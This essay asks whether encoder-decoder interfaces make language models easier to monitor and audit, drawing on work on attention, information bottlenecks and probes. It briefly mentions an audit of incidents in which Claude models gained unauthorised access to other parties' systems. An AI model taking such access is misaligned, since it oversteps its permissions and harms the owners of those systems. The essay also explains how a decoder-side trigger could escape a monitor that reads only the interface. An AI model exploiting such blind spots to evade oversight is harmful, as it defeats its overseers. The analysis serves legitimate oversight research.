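# Do explicit interfaces inside AI models make them easier to monitor?

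## Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models, and the question of where to watch them

Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models are the two main designs for neural networks that take in text and produce text. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder turns the input into a list of vectors, and the decoder generates the output, with access to the input only through that list. A decoder-only model has a single part, which handles input and output as one continuous sequence of text. Most of today's large language models are decoder-only.

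The difference matters for overseeing AI systems because the list of vectors in an encoder-decoder model is an *interface*, a place where one component passes its results to another. Anyone who wants to know what the decoder received about the input can look there. Whether they would learn anything useful depends on how the two designs work.

### Tokens, vectors and attention

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a *vector*, a list of numbers, for each one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design that nearly all current models follow, and used vectors of 512 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer performs attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately.

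Each of these operations adds its result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream has one vector per position, which every layer reads from and adds to.

Attention works by matching. For each position that needs information, the layer computes a *query*. For each position that can supply information, it computes a *key* and a *value*. All three are vectors, and the layer obtains them by multiplying the residual stream by matrices of learned numbers. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values likewise in K and V, the operation is

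Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of query and key. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps them from growing with d. The softmax function then turns each query's scores into *attention weights*, which are non-negative and sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the weights by V gives each querying position a weighted average of the values. A layer does this in several parallel units called *heads*, each with its own matrices. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer.

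In *self-attention*, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. In *cross-attention*, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another, which can be in a different language or even be a different kind of data. In the image generators that *Only-Style* (2025) describes, for example, the queries come from the image being generated, and the keys and values come from the user's text prompt.

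### One sentence through both designs

Suppose the 2017 Transformer is translating "The man sleeps" into French as "L'homme dort", and each English word is one token. The encoder represents each token as a vector and passes the three vectors through six layers. Self-attention in these layers runs in both directions, so the vector for "The" can take in information from "man". The last layer produces the *encoder output*, usually written H, which consists of three vectors of 512 numbers each, or 1,536 numbers in all. The encoder then does no further work on this sentence.

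The decoder begins with a start marker. Each of its six layers applies self-attention to the French written so far, then cross-attention to H, then the feed-forward network. The top layer's vector yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model writes "L'". The word "The" isn't enough to make that choice, because the noun determines whether French uses *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'*. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) discuss this case in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their model got "l' homme" right because it could use both "the" and "man" while writing the article. The decoder then runs again for "homme" and again for "dort", using the same H each time.

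All six decoder layers take the same H as input, each applying its own matrices to it. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) presents a method for tracing which parts of an input mattered to an output. For encoder-decoder models, the method keeps a table of the encoder positions' influence on the decoder positions but none for the reverse direction, because the decoder has no influence on the encoder.

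A decoder-only model receives a prompt such as "Translate into French: The man sleeps." and continues the same text with "L'homme dort". It has one stack of layers, in which a *causal mask* stops each position from drawing on later ones. When the model is about to write "dort", the current position draws, in each layer, on the keys and values which that layer computed for the English words. In a twelve-layer model, the English sentence therefore reaches the French through twelve sets of vectors, one per layer, and a monitor that reads only one set misses what passes through the others. Reading the prompt and writing the answer also share a vector, because the last position of the prompt both represents its own token and predicts the first token of the answer.

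*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) compares the encoder-decoder T5 with the decoder-only GPT-2, and its formulas show the same contrast. In T5, the probability of the next output token depends on the earlier output tokens and H. In GPT-2, it depends on the earlier output tokens and the input tokens themselves, with no intermediate object.

A decoder-only model still has a boundary between prompt and answer, because later tokens cannot alter earlier ones. The prompt's keys and values stay fixed once the model has computed them, and in practice the software stores them for reuse. But each layer has its own keys and values, so the boundary runs through all of them. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for deleting superfluous tokens partway through an encoder, which shortens the one list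 that all decoder layers read. Applying the method to a decoder-only model meant shortening the stored keys and values layer by layer, and the layers before the deletion point kept the full prompt.

The encoder output, H, has one vector per position, but their results also suggest that the vector at "man" does not hold only, or all of, what the model has worked out about "man". With 80% of the image tokens deleted, the models kept 90–96% of their performance on questions about charts and about text in photographs. Images are redundant, which explains some of this, but the method also deletes tokens only after several layers of attention could have copied their content into the tokens that remain.

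### How decoder-only models came to dominate

The first neural encoder-decoders for translation had a much narrower interface. In *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. The encoder's final state summarized the whole phrase, and the decoder worked from that summary. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) translated full sentences this way, representing each one by 8,000 numbers regardless of length.

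Bahdanau and colleagues called the fixed-size vector a *bottleneck* and suspected that it hurt the translation of long sentences. Their encoder instead passed on a vector for every source word. For each word of the translation, the decoder computed weights over those vectors and received their weighted average. This was the attention mechanism, three years before the Transformer. The weights could be plotted as a grid, with English along one side and French along the other, which the paper describes as an intuitive way to inspect which source words had mattered. In the translation of "European Economic Area", the decoder gave the most weight to "Area" when it produced "zone", then to "Economic" and then to "European" for the next two words.

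Vaswani and colleagues dropped the recurrent networks in 2017 and kept the two-part structure. The GPT series of language models later prompted the shift to a single stack. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, attribute this shift mostly to the success of those models rather than to any lack of capability in the older design. The Google DeepMind team tested this by training both kinds at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network). The decoder-only models used computing power more efficiently in pretraining and did much better on tasks they had not been specifically trained for. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, the encoder-decoders caught up and produced their answers more efficiently. The comparison put the encoder-decoders at some disadvantage, because they learned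 to predict only half as many tokens from the same data.

So worse performance does not seem to be the reason the field abandoned the interface, at least for models up to 8 billion parameters. I would not extend this conclusion to the largest models, which are far bigger than any in the comparison.

### Where encoder-decoders survive, and what T5Gemma 2 merges

Encoder-decoders have stayed in use for tasks with a clear input and a separate output. In OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, for example, the encoder processes sound and the decoder produces text. *T5Gemma* (Zhang, Suganthan and Hora, 2025) announces a family of encoder-decoders that Google made by converting its decoder-only Gemma models. It lists translation, summarisation and question answering among the tasks at which encoder-decoders often excel.

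The successor came out in December 2025, with 270 million, 1 billion or 4 billion parameters in each half. In it, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025), in *T5Gemma 2*, changed the very operation that joins the halves. An ordinary decoder layer performs self-attention and cross-attention as separate steps, each with its own softmax. T5Gemma 2 performs them as one. If X stands for the decoder's own vectors, the layer computes

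Q = XW_q,  K = [X; H]W_k,  V = [X; H]W_v

where the W's are learned matrices and [X; H] means the two lists joined end to end. A single softmax then spreads the weight over the French words written so far and the English words together.

This change obscures the attention weights more than the interface. The encoder still computes H separately and beforehand, and every decoder layer still reads the same final H. But the weights on the input, which used to sum to one at every step even when the next token had nothing to do with the input, now sum to one minus the total weight on the decoder's own text. A tool that expects a full distribution over the input would need adjusting, but someone could record the input's share of the attention as a new quantity.

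In a test on an earlier, text-only model, the merger saved 6.5% of the parameters and lowered the average benchmark score from 47.8 to 47.5. Keeping cross-attention separate but using it in only one in six decoder layers lowered the score more, to 46.5.

Alexander, Bradley and colleagues (2026) also use a joint softmax in *Block-Based Double Decoders*. They explain that with two separate softmaxes, the layer must give the input as much weight as its own text, even when only one of them matters. Their design, from Brown University, has a "context decoder" that processes the prompt and a "generation decoder" that writes the output. During training, they split each text into blocks. Tokens draw directly on others in the same block but receive earlier blocks only through the context decoder's output, so the hand-over exists in training as well as in use. Unlike a normal encoder, the context decoder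 reads strictly from left to right, so in the example sentence its vector for "The" would hold nothing about "man".

The largest models in that study had 100 million parameters. At that size, the double decoder's prediction error was about 0.2 nats (a logarithmic unit) higher than the decoder-only model's, and a conventional encoder-decoder's was about 0.7 nats higher. The experiments were small and aimed at efficiency, and the double-decoder design cuts the memory for stored keys and values by two thirds. Efficiency is also the stated reason for merging attention in T5Gemma 2. The explicit interface has returned for the sake of efficiency, and any benefit to oversight would be a by-product.

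### Monitoring, auditing and the hypothesis

Oversight covers two activities that require different things from an interface. *Monitoring* means watching a system while it runs, to flag or stop particular outputs. For example, a program that stops suspect translations from reaching the customer is a monitor. *Auditing* means examining a system before use or after the fact, to learn how it behaves and why. The AI company Anthropic was auditing when it studied four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other parties' systems (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

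The same interface could work well for a monitor and badly for an auditor, or the reverse. A monitor has to keep pace with the model and handle every request, so it needs a signal that takes little compute and rarely raises a false alarm. An auditor can spend weeks on one output, and can change the input and run the model again.

The hypothesis being tested is that a model with an explicit interface is easier to oversee than one without. The example sentence shows why this is appealing. In the encoder-decoder, all the decoder's information about "The man sleeps" comes from one list of vectors, which is complete before the first French word appears. In the decoder-only model, the same information arrives at every layer. Vaswani and colleagues suggested in 2017 that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", but this lends the hypothesis little support because decoder-only models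 also use self-attention.

Knowing where to look also doesn't guarantee that we can interpret what we find. *Exploring Pose-based Sign Language Translation (2025)*, for example, used a T5 encoder-decoder to translate video of signing into text, and examined its cross-attention. In one clip, the weights peaked at frames 46–48, exactly where the signer made the sign for the word "SIGN". In other clips, to the researchers' surprise, the decoder drew on a stretch of video in which nobody was signing. We can't tell from the weights alone whether this was a fault in the model or whether the encoder had stored useful information at an odd position.

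A fair test would compare two models that are nearly identical except for the interface. Gemma 3 and T5Gemma 2 come fairly close, since T5Gemma 2 started from Gemma 3's parameters. But T5Gemma 2 then trained on about 2 trillion more tokens, and it has two stacks where Gemma 3 has one, so a difference in how easily people can oversee them would not be due to the interface alone.

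## What a monitor gains from a point that all information must cross

Three properties can make an interface a good place to monitor. An interface is *complete* if there is no *side path*, meaning no other route by which the receiving component gets information about the input. A monitor at a complete interface can therefore check everything that component receives about the input. An interface is *narrow* if its capacity is so limited that the sending component has to leave something out, which gives the monitor less to check. It is *legible* if a person or program can tell what its contents mean, which lets the monitor base a decision on them. The word *bottleneck* usually means an interface that is both complete and narrow.

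An interface can have any of these properties without the others. The encoder output H is complete, but it has room for everything in the input, and nobody can read its vectors by looking at them. If an engineer averages the vectors into one and gives the decoder only the average, the interface is much smaller but just as hard to read. If the encoder adds a one-word topic label, such as "medicine", but the decoder still reads H, the label is narrow and legible, but a monitor that reads only the label misses almost everything. When a search program passes the full text of a 300-page document to a summariser, the interface is complete and legible, but the monitor has to read 300 pages.

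Side paths are easy to leave in by accident. Vázquez, Raganato and colleagues (2018), in *Multilingual NMT with a language-independent attention bridge*, put a fixed-size layer between the encoder and decoder of a translation system. Their decoder was a recurrent network, which needs a starting state. A common choice, the encoder's last state, would have carried information about the sentence around the layer. They instead started the decoder from the average of the layer's vectors, so everything it received from the encoder had passed through the layer.

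### What the encoder-decoder guarantees

Call the source text x and the output y. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, H(x))

The right-hand side depends on the source only through H(x), so p(y | x) = p(y | H(x)). If two sources produce the same H, the decoder assigns the same probabilities to every possible output. An auditor can also experiment by swapping in the H of a different sentence, and the decoder will behave exactly as if it had received that sentence. In a decoder-only model, the same swap means replacing the stored keys and values in every layer.

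The equation also has a consequence for quantities of information. The *mutual information* I(A; B) is the number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B, on average. There are two ways to split up what H and Y together reveal about X:

I(X; H, Y) = I(X; H) + I(X; Y | H)

I(X; H, Y) = I(X; Y) + I(X; H | Y)

The last term of the first line is zero, because X has no effect on Y beyond its effect on H. The last term of the second line cannot be negative. Therefore

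I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; H)

By the *data-processing inequality*, the translation cannot carry more information about the source than H does, so a monitor that reads H has access to at least as much information about the source as one that reads the translation.

The guarantee follows from the architecture, so it holds however the developers trained the model. It also holds for T5Gemma 2, whose merged attention still takes the input from H. But it covers only what enters through the encoder. Instructions that a developer places at the start of the decoder's text reach the decoder without crossing H.

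### What the decoder adds after the hand-over

Limiting how much the decoder learns about the source does not limit what the decoder can do with that information. One bit is enough to choose between two long texts. If training had caused a decoder to mistranslate whenever the source mentions a certain company, H would need to convey only that the company is mentioned. Any accurate encoding of the sentence does that, so a monitor would find nothing unusual in H, because the fault would be entirely in the decoder's parameters.

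The decoder also computes a great deal that never appears in H. If the source is a puzzle, the decoder could solve it in its own layers after the encoder has finished, and H might contain only the puzzle. A separate property, *opaque serial depth*, measures how many steps a system can take before anything readable appears.

The decoder also depends on its own earlier output, which appears in the equation as y₁, …, yₜ₋₁. When a program samples tokens according to their probabilities, it may translate "The man sleeps" as "L'homme dort" on one run and "L'homme est endormi" on the next. Once the decoder has written "est", the rest of the sentence has to fit it. H is identical in both runs, so no monitor could tell from H which translation the user received. H does fix the probability of every possible translation, but the monitor would have to run the decoder to obtain those probabilities.

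A decoder's own knowledge can make it hard to measure what an interface contains. In *SONAR*, Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) built a translation system that passes each sentence through a single vector, and tested the vector by having a decoder turn it back into text. They warn that some of the recovered information may come from the decoder's skill as a language model rather than from the vector. For example, if the vector encoded only "professor of medicine at Dalhousie", the decoder could probably add "University" itself.

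### How much room the interface has

Suppose a source has 100 tokens, the vocabulary has 32,768 tokens, and each vector has 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each. Choosing one token conveys at most 15 bits, since 32,768 is 2¹⁵.

| | Calculation | Room in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | 15 | 15 |
| The source text | 100 × 15 | 1,500 |
| One vector for the whole text | 1,024 × 16 | 16,384 |
| Encoder output H | 100 × 1,024 × 16 | 1,638,400 |
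| Stored keys and values, 24-layer decoder-only model | 100 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 × 16 | 78,643,200 |

The last row assumes that each layer stores a full-width key and value for every token. Many current models store less to save memory.

H has about 1,100 times as much room as the text needs, but it can hold no more information about the source than x does, which is at most 1,500 bits. This is because the encoder computes H from x and from parameters that are the same for every input. The extra width means only that the encoder doesn't have to drop anything. The encoder-decoder guarantees that the information passes through H, but it does little to limit the amount. By the data-processing inequality, the output can carry at most 1,500 bits about a source that contains only 1,500 bits, which is true of any translation program.

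In terms of information alone, a monitor would do as well to read the source text, which is complete, legible and far smaller than H. The reason to read H is that mutual information doesn't measure the work needed to extract an answer. The text "The bank was steep" determines which sense of "bank" the writer meant, but a program has to work that out. The encoder may already have done this, and a monitor might also learn from H that the encoder chose the wrong sense.

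There is good evidence that wide activations keep all the information in the input, at least in decoder-only models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, with probability one, different prompts give different vectors at the last position. It also presents an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the vectors of one layer by trying every token in the vocabulary as the first token, keeping the one whose vector matches, and repeating this for each later token. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) concludes that, for privacy purposes, anyone who stores such vectors is handling a "functionally lossless copy" of the user's input. The proof doesn't cover encoders, but the sizes above wouldn't force an encoder to discard information either.

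These results also show why completeness has to mean that all information passes through the interface, not just that the interface encodes all of it. The vector at the last position of a prompt may identify the whole prompt, but later tokens still use the keys and values at all the other positions. Overwriting that vector to remove a dangerous instruction would therefore leave the instruction available at those positions, whereas overwriting H in an encoder-decoder removes it.

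A single vector of 16,384 bits is narrow compared with H but has room for 1,092 tokens of 15 bits each. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a vector's capacity a language model can use. They kept the model's parameters fixed, placed one extra vector before the text, and adjusted the vector's numbers until the model reproduced the text with at least 99% of tokens correct. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens. For random sequences of words, which the model cannot predict, the limit was 792 tokens. The text's predictability mattered more than its length, because the vector has to supply only what the model would not have guessed.

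A vector for Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits in theory, but on passages from books it supplied only about 2,120 usable bits. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which repeats the exercise by adding tokens until perfect reconstruction fails, finds that the fixed model doing the reconstruction sets the limit. How much an interface can carry therefore depends partly on the component that reads it. In both studies the researchers searched for a separate vector for each text. Ordinary encoders do much worse, and Kuratov and colleagues say their best lossless compression is typically around ten tokens per vector. Kuratov and colleagues' result is a warning about how much could fit through a small interface, though normal models may not come near that amount.

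### The information bottleneck

If a small vector is not necessarily narrow, a designer who wants a real limit has to impose it in bits. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, gave the standard formulation. Let X be a signal, T a target that someone wants to know, and Z a compressed code made from X. For speech, T might be the words, in which case Z can drop the speaker's accent. If T is the speaker's identity, the accent is worth keeping. The best code minimises

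I(Z; X) − β I(Z; T)

The first term penalizes everything Z retains about the signal, and the second rewards what it retains about the target. With β at zero, the best code maps every signal to the same point. As β grows, the code becomes more detailed. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) derives the trade-off from the data-processing inequality, by which Z can never contain more information about the target than X does.

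In Tishby's information bottleneck, the target is the right answer, whereas the guarantee for encoder-decoders concerns the answer the model gives. Tishby's code depends on the target only through the signal. In a neural network, the prediction also depends on the signal only through the code. *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) works out how the two assumptions fit together. Even if a monitor finds that the code contains a lot of information about the right answer, the decoder may not use it.

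Mutual information is hard to compute for neural networks, so Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both terms with quantities that are easy to estimate. Their encoder outputs the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution p(z | x), and the system draws Z from it at random. The decoder q(t | z) predicts the target from Z. How well it predicts gives a lower bound on I(Z; T), because a better decoder could only extract more. For the other term they chose a fixed reference distribution r(z). The average distance of p(z | x) from r(z) is an upper bound on I(Z; X). The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. Training then minimises, averaged over the examples,

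E[−log q(t | z)] + β KL(p(z | x) ‖ r(z))

Here β multiplies the compression term, so a larger β means a narrower code, the reverse of Tishby's convention. The random noise narrows the code because the decoder cannot reliably tell two inputs apart when their distributions overlap, however many numbers Z contains.

Alemi and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, using a code of 256 numbers. The error rate was 1.13%, against 1.38% for an ordinary network. The best results came when the code carried roughly 10 to 100 bits about the image, although at 16 bits per number it would have had room for 4,096 bits. The error rate rose sharply once the code carried less than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is too few to distinguish ten digits.

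An auditor of such a system can measure the KL term on new data to get an upper limit on how much information crosses the interface on average. A limit of 50 bits rules out a verbatim copy of a long document, but not a one-bit trigger, and an average can hide a rare input for which far more gets through. The objective also doesn't make the code readable. Concept bottleneck models address readability separately by passing on only scores for concepts that people have named.

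Compression may also remove information the monitor needs. A code for handwritten digits can drop the handwriting style, in which case a monitor can't use the code to identify the writer. This doesn't matter if the monitor only has to track what influences the output, because the decoder doesn't receive the style either. But it would make it harder for an investigator to reconstruct the original input from stored codes.

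### What narrowing cost in translation

The early neural systems with a fixed-size vector translated poorly. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) compared one with Moses, a conventional system that translates phrase by phrase. The paper measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. On English-to-French news, the neural system scored 13.9 and Moses 33.3. On sentences of 10 to 20 words, the scores were closer, at 21.0 and 32.0.

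Like Bahdanau and colleagues, the team blamed the vector's limited size. The experiment cannot establish this, because they trained the network only on sentences of up to 30 words and with a vocabulary of 30,000 words. The errors are still informative. The network translated a sentence about the rules for cannabis businesses near schools into grammatical French about children's rights and a blood-collection company. When the interface failed to deliver the content, the decoder still produced a plausible sentence, so a reader who saw only the French would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

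After attention had removed the fixed-size vector, some researchers put one back so they could study a single representation of each sentence. Cífka and Bojar (2018), in *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?*, computed a fixed number of weighted averages of the encoder's vectors, one per attention head, and let the decoder attend to those. In English-to-Czech translation, unrestricted attention scored 22.2 BLEU. Eight heads with 1,000 numbers in total scored 18.4, one head with 1,000 numbers scored 14.8, and a decoder that received only the encoder's final state, as its starting state, scored 10.8.

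They then used the vectors for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or whether one sentence implies another. The ranking was almost reversed, with the eight-head version averaging 70.0% over ten classification tasks and the final-state version 73.2%. Across the Czech models, most measures of meaning correlated negatively with BLEU, at −0.57 on average. The heads seemed to cut each sentence into segments of about equal length, so the same idea ended up in a different part of the vector when the word order changed. That helps a decoder reproduce the sentence but makes the vector harder for other programs to use.

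Vázquez, Raganato and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Study of Inner-Attention-Based Sentence Representations in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, disputed that this conflict exists. They used the layer from their 2018 paper, which they call an *attention bridge*. In 2018, a bridge of ten vectors had usually lowered scores on image captions by less than 1 BLEU point. In the new study they varied the bridge's size and used proceedings of the European Parliament. From English to German, bridges of 1, 10, 25 and 50 vectors scored 15.0, 20.3, 21.3 and 21.9 BLEU, and a model without a bridge scored 22.7. Larger bridges also did better on tasks for which the researchers trained a classifier, but smaller ones did better when the test compared two vectors for similarity, with no training.

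The two studies conflict less than this suggests, because they varied different things. Cífka and Bojar's clearest pattern came from dividing a vector of fixed size among more heads, while Vázquez's team made the whole interface larger. When Cífka and Bojar also enlarged the vector, from 1,000 to 4,000 numbers with four heads, BLEU rose from 17.1 to 17.9 and classification accuracy from 70.8% to 71.2%. A larger interface seems to help both translation and classification. How easily another program can use the contents depends on how they are arranged and on whether that program can be trained to read them.

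The loss from the 50-vector bridge came entirely from sentences of more than 45 words. The bridge only begins to compress at about that length, because an ordinary encoder output has one vector per token. For most sentences, the bridge was no smaller than H. The same is true of the Transformer experiments in *I Have an Attention Bridge to Sell You* (Mickus, Vázquez and Attieh, 2024), which also used 50 vectors. On United Nations documents, the bridged models scored 26.4 BLEU, and otherwise similar models without a bridge scored 26.6. These results don't show that narrowing the interface barely reduces translation quality.

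Systems that pass each sentence through a single vector are a harder test. Duquenne and colleagues started from a standard translation model, averaged its encoder output into one vector, and trained the model further. Averaged over 200 languages, the score fell from 35.2 to 33.2 for translation into English and from 24.9 to 21.1 for translation out of it. The system's successor, described in *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), passes each sentence through 1,024 numbers and has closed most of the gap for translation into English. On the 200-language FLORES test, it scored 55.4 on chrF++, which measures overlap in characters as well as words, against 55.8 for the conventional translation model NLLB-3B. On xCOMET, a quality rating assigned by a neural network, it scored 0.878 against NLLB-3B's 0.849. The paper attributes such results partly to the decoder's training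 and capacity, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the vector holds.

A single vector has therefore become a practical interface for translating sentences. But in the worked example, a 30-token sentence needs at most 450 bits, while the vector's 1,024 numbers provide 16,384 bits. In one comparison, Duquenne and colleagues trained the system only to translate, and its attempts to reproduce the original sentence from the vector scored 28.6. When they also trained it to reproduce sentences, that score rose to 94.6, close to a verbatim copy, while the score for translation into English fell from 33.2 to 17.6. The vector was the same size both times, so an auditor could not have told from its size whether it held a near-copy of the sentence.

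## Reading the encoder's output with probes

People can't interpret H by looking at it, but a small program may be able to. A *probe* is a classifier that takes a vector from inside a network and predicts a property that people have labelled, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If it predicts well on new sentences, the vector contains information about that property that a simple program can extract. Translation encoders were among the first language networks that researchers probed, so there is a fair amount of evidence about what H contains.

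### How to train a probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether H shows the part of speech of each word in "The man sleeps". Spelling alone doesn't determine the part of speech, because "man" is a noun here but a verb in "They man the lifeboats". The auditor could use the method from *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), in which Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues trained a translation model and froze its parameters. They ran sentences through the encoder and saved each word's vector with its correct tag. Then they trained a classifier to predict the tag from the vector, and tested it on other sentences.

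The simplest probe is linear. For a vector h, it computes softmax(Ah + b), where the matrix A has one row per tag and b has one number per tag. With vectors of 512 numbers and 17 tags, training sets 17 × 512 + 17 = 8,721 numbers, while the translation model has tens of millions. Many studies instead use a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small network with one or two hidden layers that can pick up patterns a linear probe misses.

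A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If a fifth of all words are nouns, a program that labels every word a noun is right 20% of the time. A stricter baseline is to probe the word vectors before they enter the encoder, which shows how much the encoder's layers added. Researchers also probe networks with random, untrained parameters.

### What the probes found in translation encoders

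In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016), Shi, Padhi and Knight used probes to predict syntactic properties of English sentences from the hidden vectors of a translation model's encoder. Such models learn from pairs of sentences with no grammatical labels, so any grammar in the vectors is a by-product of learning to translate and may differ from what a linguist would expect. *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020) compared translation encoders with a conventional grammar-based parser, which often did well on the sentences where the encoders did badly.

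Belinkov's team studied word structure in recurrent encoder-decoders with attention, trained on TED talks. On the Arabic-to-English model, the probe matched an automatic tagger's part-of-speech labels for 89.62% of Arabic words. On text that people had tagged, it matched 80.31% of the labels. When the encoder built each word's vector from its letters, the two scores rose to 95.35% and 93.66%. Arabic marks the definite article with a prefix and many plurals with a suffix, so a word's spelling reveals a lot about its grammar.

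H comes from the encoder's last layer, but the probes read grammar better from the first of the models' two layers. This held in every language tested, even though adding the second layer improved the translations.

The target language also affected tagging accuracy. The team trained models on the same Arabic sentences with English, German or Hebrew translations. The Arabic vectors were best for tagging when the model translated into English and worst when it translated into Hebrew, although Hebrew word structure is much closer to Arabic. The English model may have done best because translating into English is easier, but doing well on the training task doesn't guarantee better vectors for tagging. A model trained only to reproduce the Arabic did so almost perfectly, yet its vectors were worse for tagging than those of the translation models. An encoder can therefore preserve enough information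 to reconstruct a sentence while making its grammar harder to extract.

Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, repeated the exercise on Transformers with six encoder layers, translating from English into seven languages. As a probe they used a single small decoder layer, which wrote out a tag for each word in turn. The results for the English-to-Czech model were:

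| Encoder layer | Part of speech, % correct | Meaning category, % correct | Part-of-speech outputs of the wrong length, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.13 | 83.99 | 7.70 |
| 2 | 92.79 | 84.84 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 93.20 | 85.17 | 5.40 |
| 4 | 92.24 | 85.34 | 9.50 |
| 5 | 91.66 | 85.29 | 10.80 |
| 6 | 87.14 | 86.27 | 19.10 |

Probes read parts of speech best from the third layer and the 80 meaning categories best from the sixth. Whether H is a good place for a monitor would therefore depend on the property. The amount of training data made a bigger difference than the layer. The Czech model was trained on about 51 million sentence pairs and the Turkish model on about 200,000. On the Turkish model, the best part-of-speech score from any layer was 68.47%.

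The last column shows how probes can mislead. The models used whole words as tokens, so the number of vectors in H reveals the sentence length at every layer. Raganato and Tiedemann conclude that information about length starts to vanish after the third layer, but it was still there and the probe got worse at extracting it. Some of the fall in part-of-speech scores at the sixth layer may have the same cause, since a probe that miscounts the words also puts tags on the wrong ones.

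### Encoder against decoder

If the interface were an unusually readable part of the model, probes should do better there than in the decoder. Belinkov and colleagues compared the two on Arabic words, using the encoder of an Arabic-to-English model and the decoder of an English-to-Arabic one. In the corrected results, the probe scored 89.62% on the encoder and 86.71% on the decoder. The paper originally gave the decoder 43.93%, which made the encoder's advantage look large, and concluded that decoders with attention learn little about word structure. The comparison slightly favours the decoder in one respect, because it received the correct Arabic words one by one during the test. Raganato and Tiedemann didn't probe the decoder.

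The same experiment provides a better argument for the interface. When the team removed attention, the score on the encoder's vectors fell from 89.62% to 74.10%, but the score on the decoder's only from 86.71% to 85.54%. Without attention, the decoder never reads the vectors for individual words, so training puts less pressure on the encoder to keep each word's grammar at that word's position. This suggests that vectors become more readable when another component has to read them. But removing attention also cut the Arabic-to-English translation score from 24.69 to 11.88 BLEU, so the encoder may simply have been worse overall.

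### When the probe does the work

Wide vectors tend to preserve the whole input, which creates a problem for probing. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data could learn any task from such a vector. A probe that tags 97% of words correctly may be reading tags that the network computed, or it may be recognising each word and supplying the usual tag, which it learned in its own training.

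Their *control task* measures how well a probe can memorise labels for words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "man" might always count as a preposition. The network has no reason to represent these tags, so the probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

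They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real parts of speech right and 71.2% of the random ones. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3% and 92.8%. The selectivities are

Linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

MLP: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The MLP's accuracy was 0.1 points higher on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. With its hidden layer cut to 10 units, it still scored 97.2% on the real tags, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes, but it didn't reliably help.

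This weakens the translation studies but doesn't overturn them. Belinkov's team used an MLP with dropout and typically 500 hidden units, the kind of probe Hewitt and Liang found unselective. Their linear probe gave lower scores but similar trends, so their comparisons between encoders are probably sound. But 89.62% is not a good measure of how much of the grammatical analysis the encoder had done.

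The comparisons between layers are less reliable. On ELMo, a linear probe was more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The probe may have done better on the first layer only because words are easier to recognise there. The same could be true of the lower layers of translation encoders, and none of the translation results above include a control task to check this.

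Other researchers have criticised control tasks. A control task always gives "love" the same tag, although in natural language the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this rewards pure memorisation and makes the control too unlike language to be a fair comparison. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe that looked most selective by another test scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Judged by that gap, it would have been the least selective.

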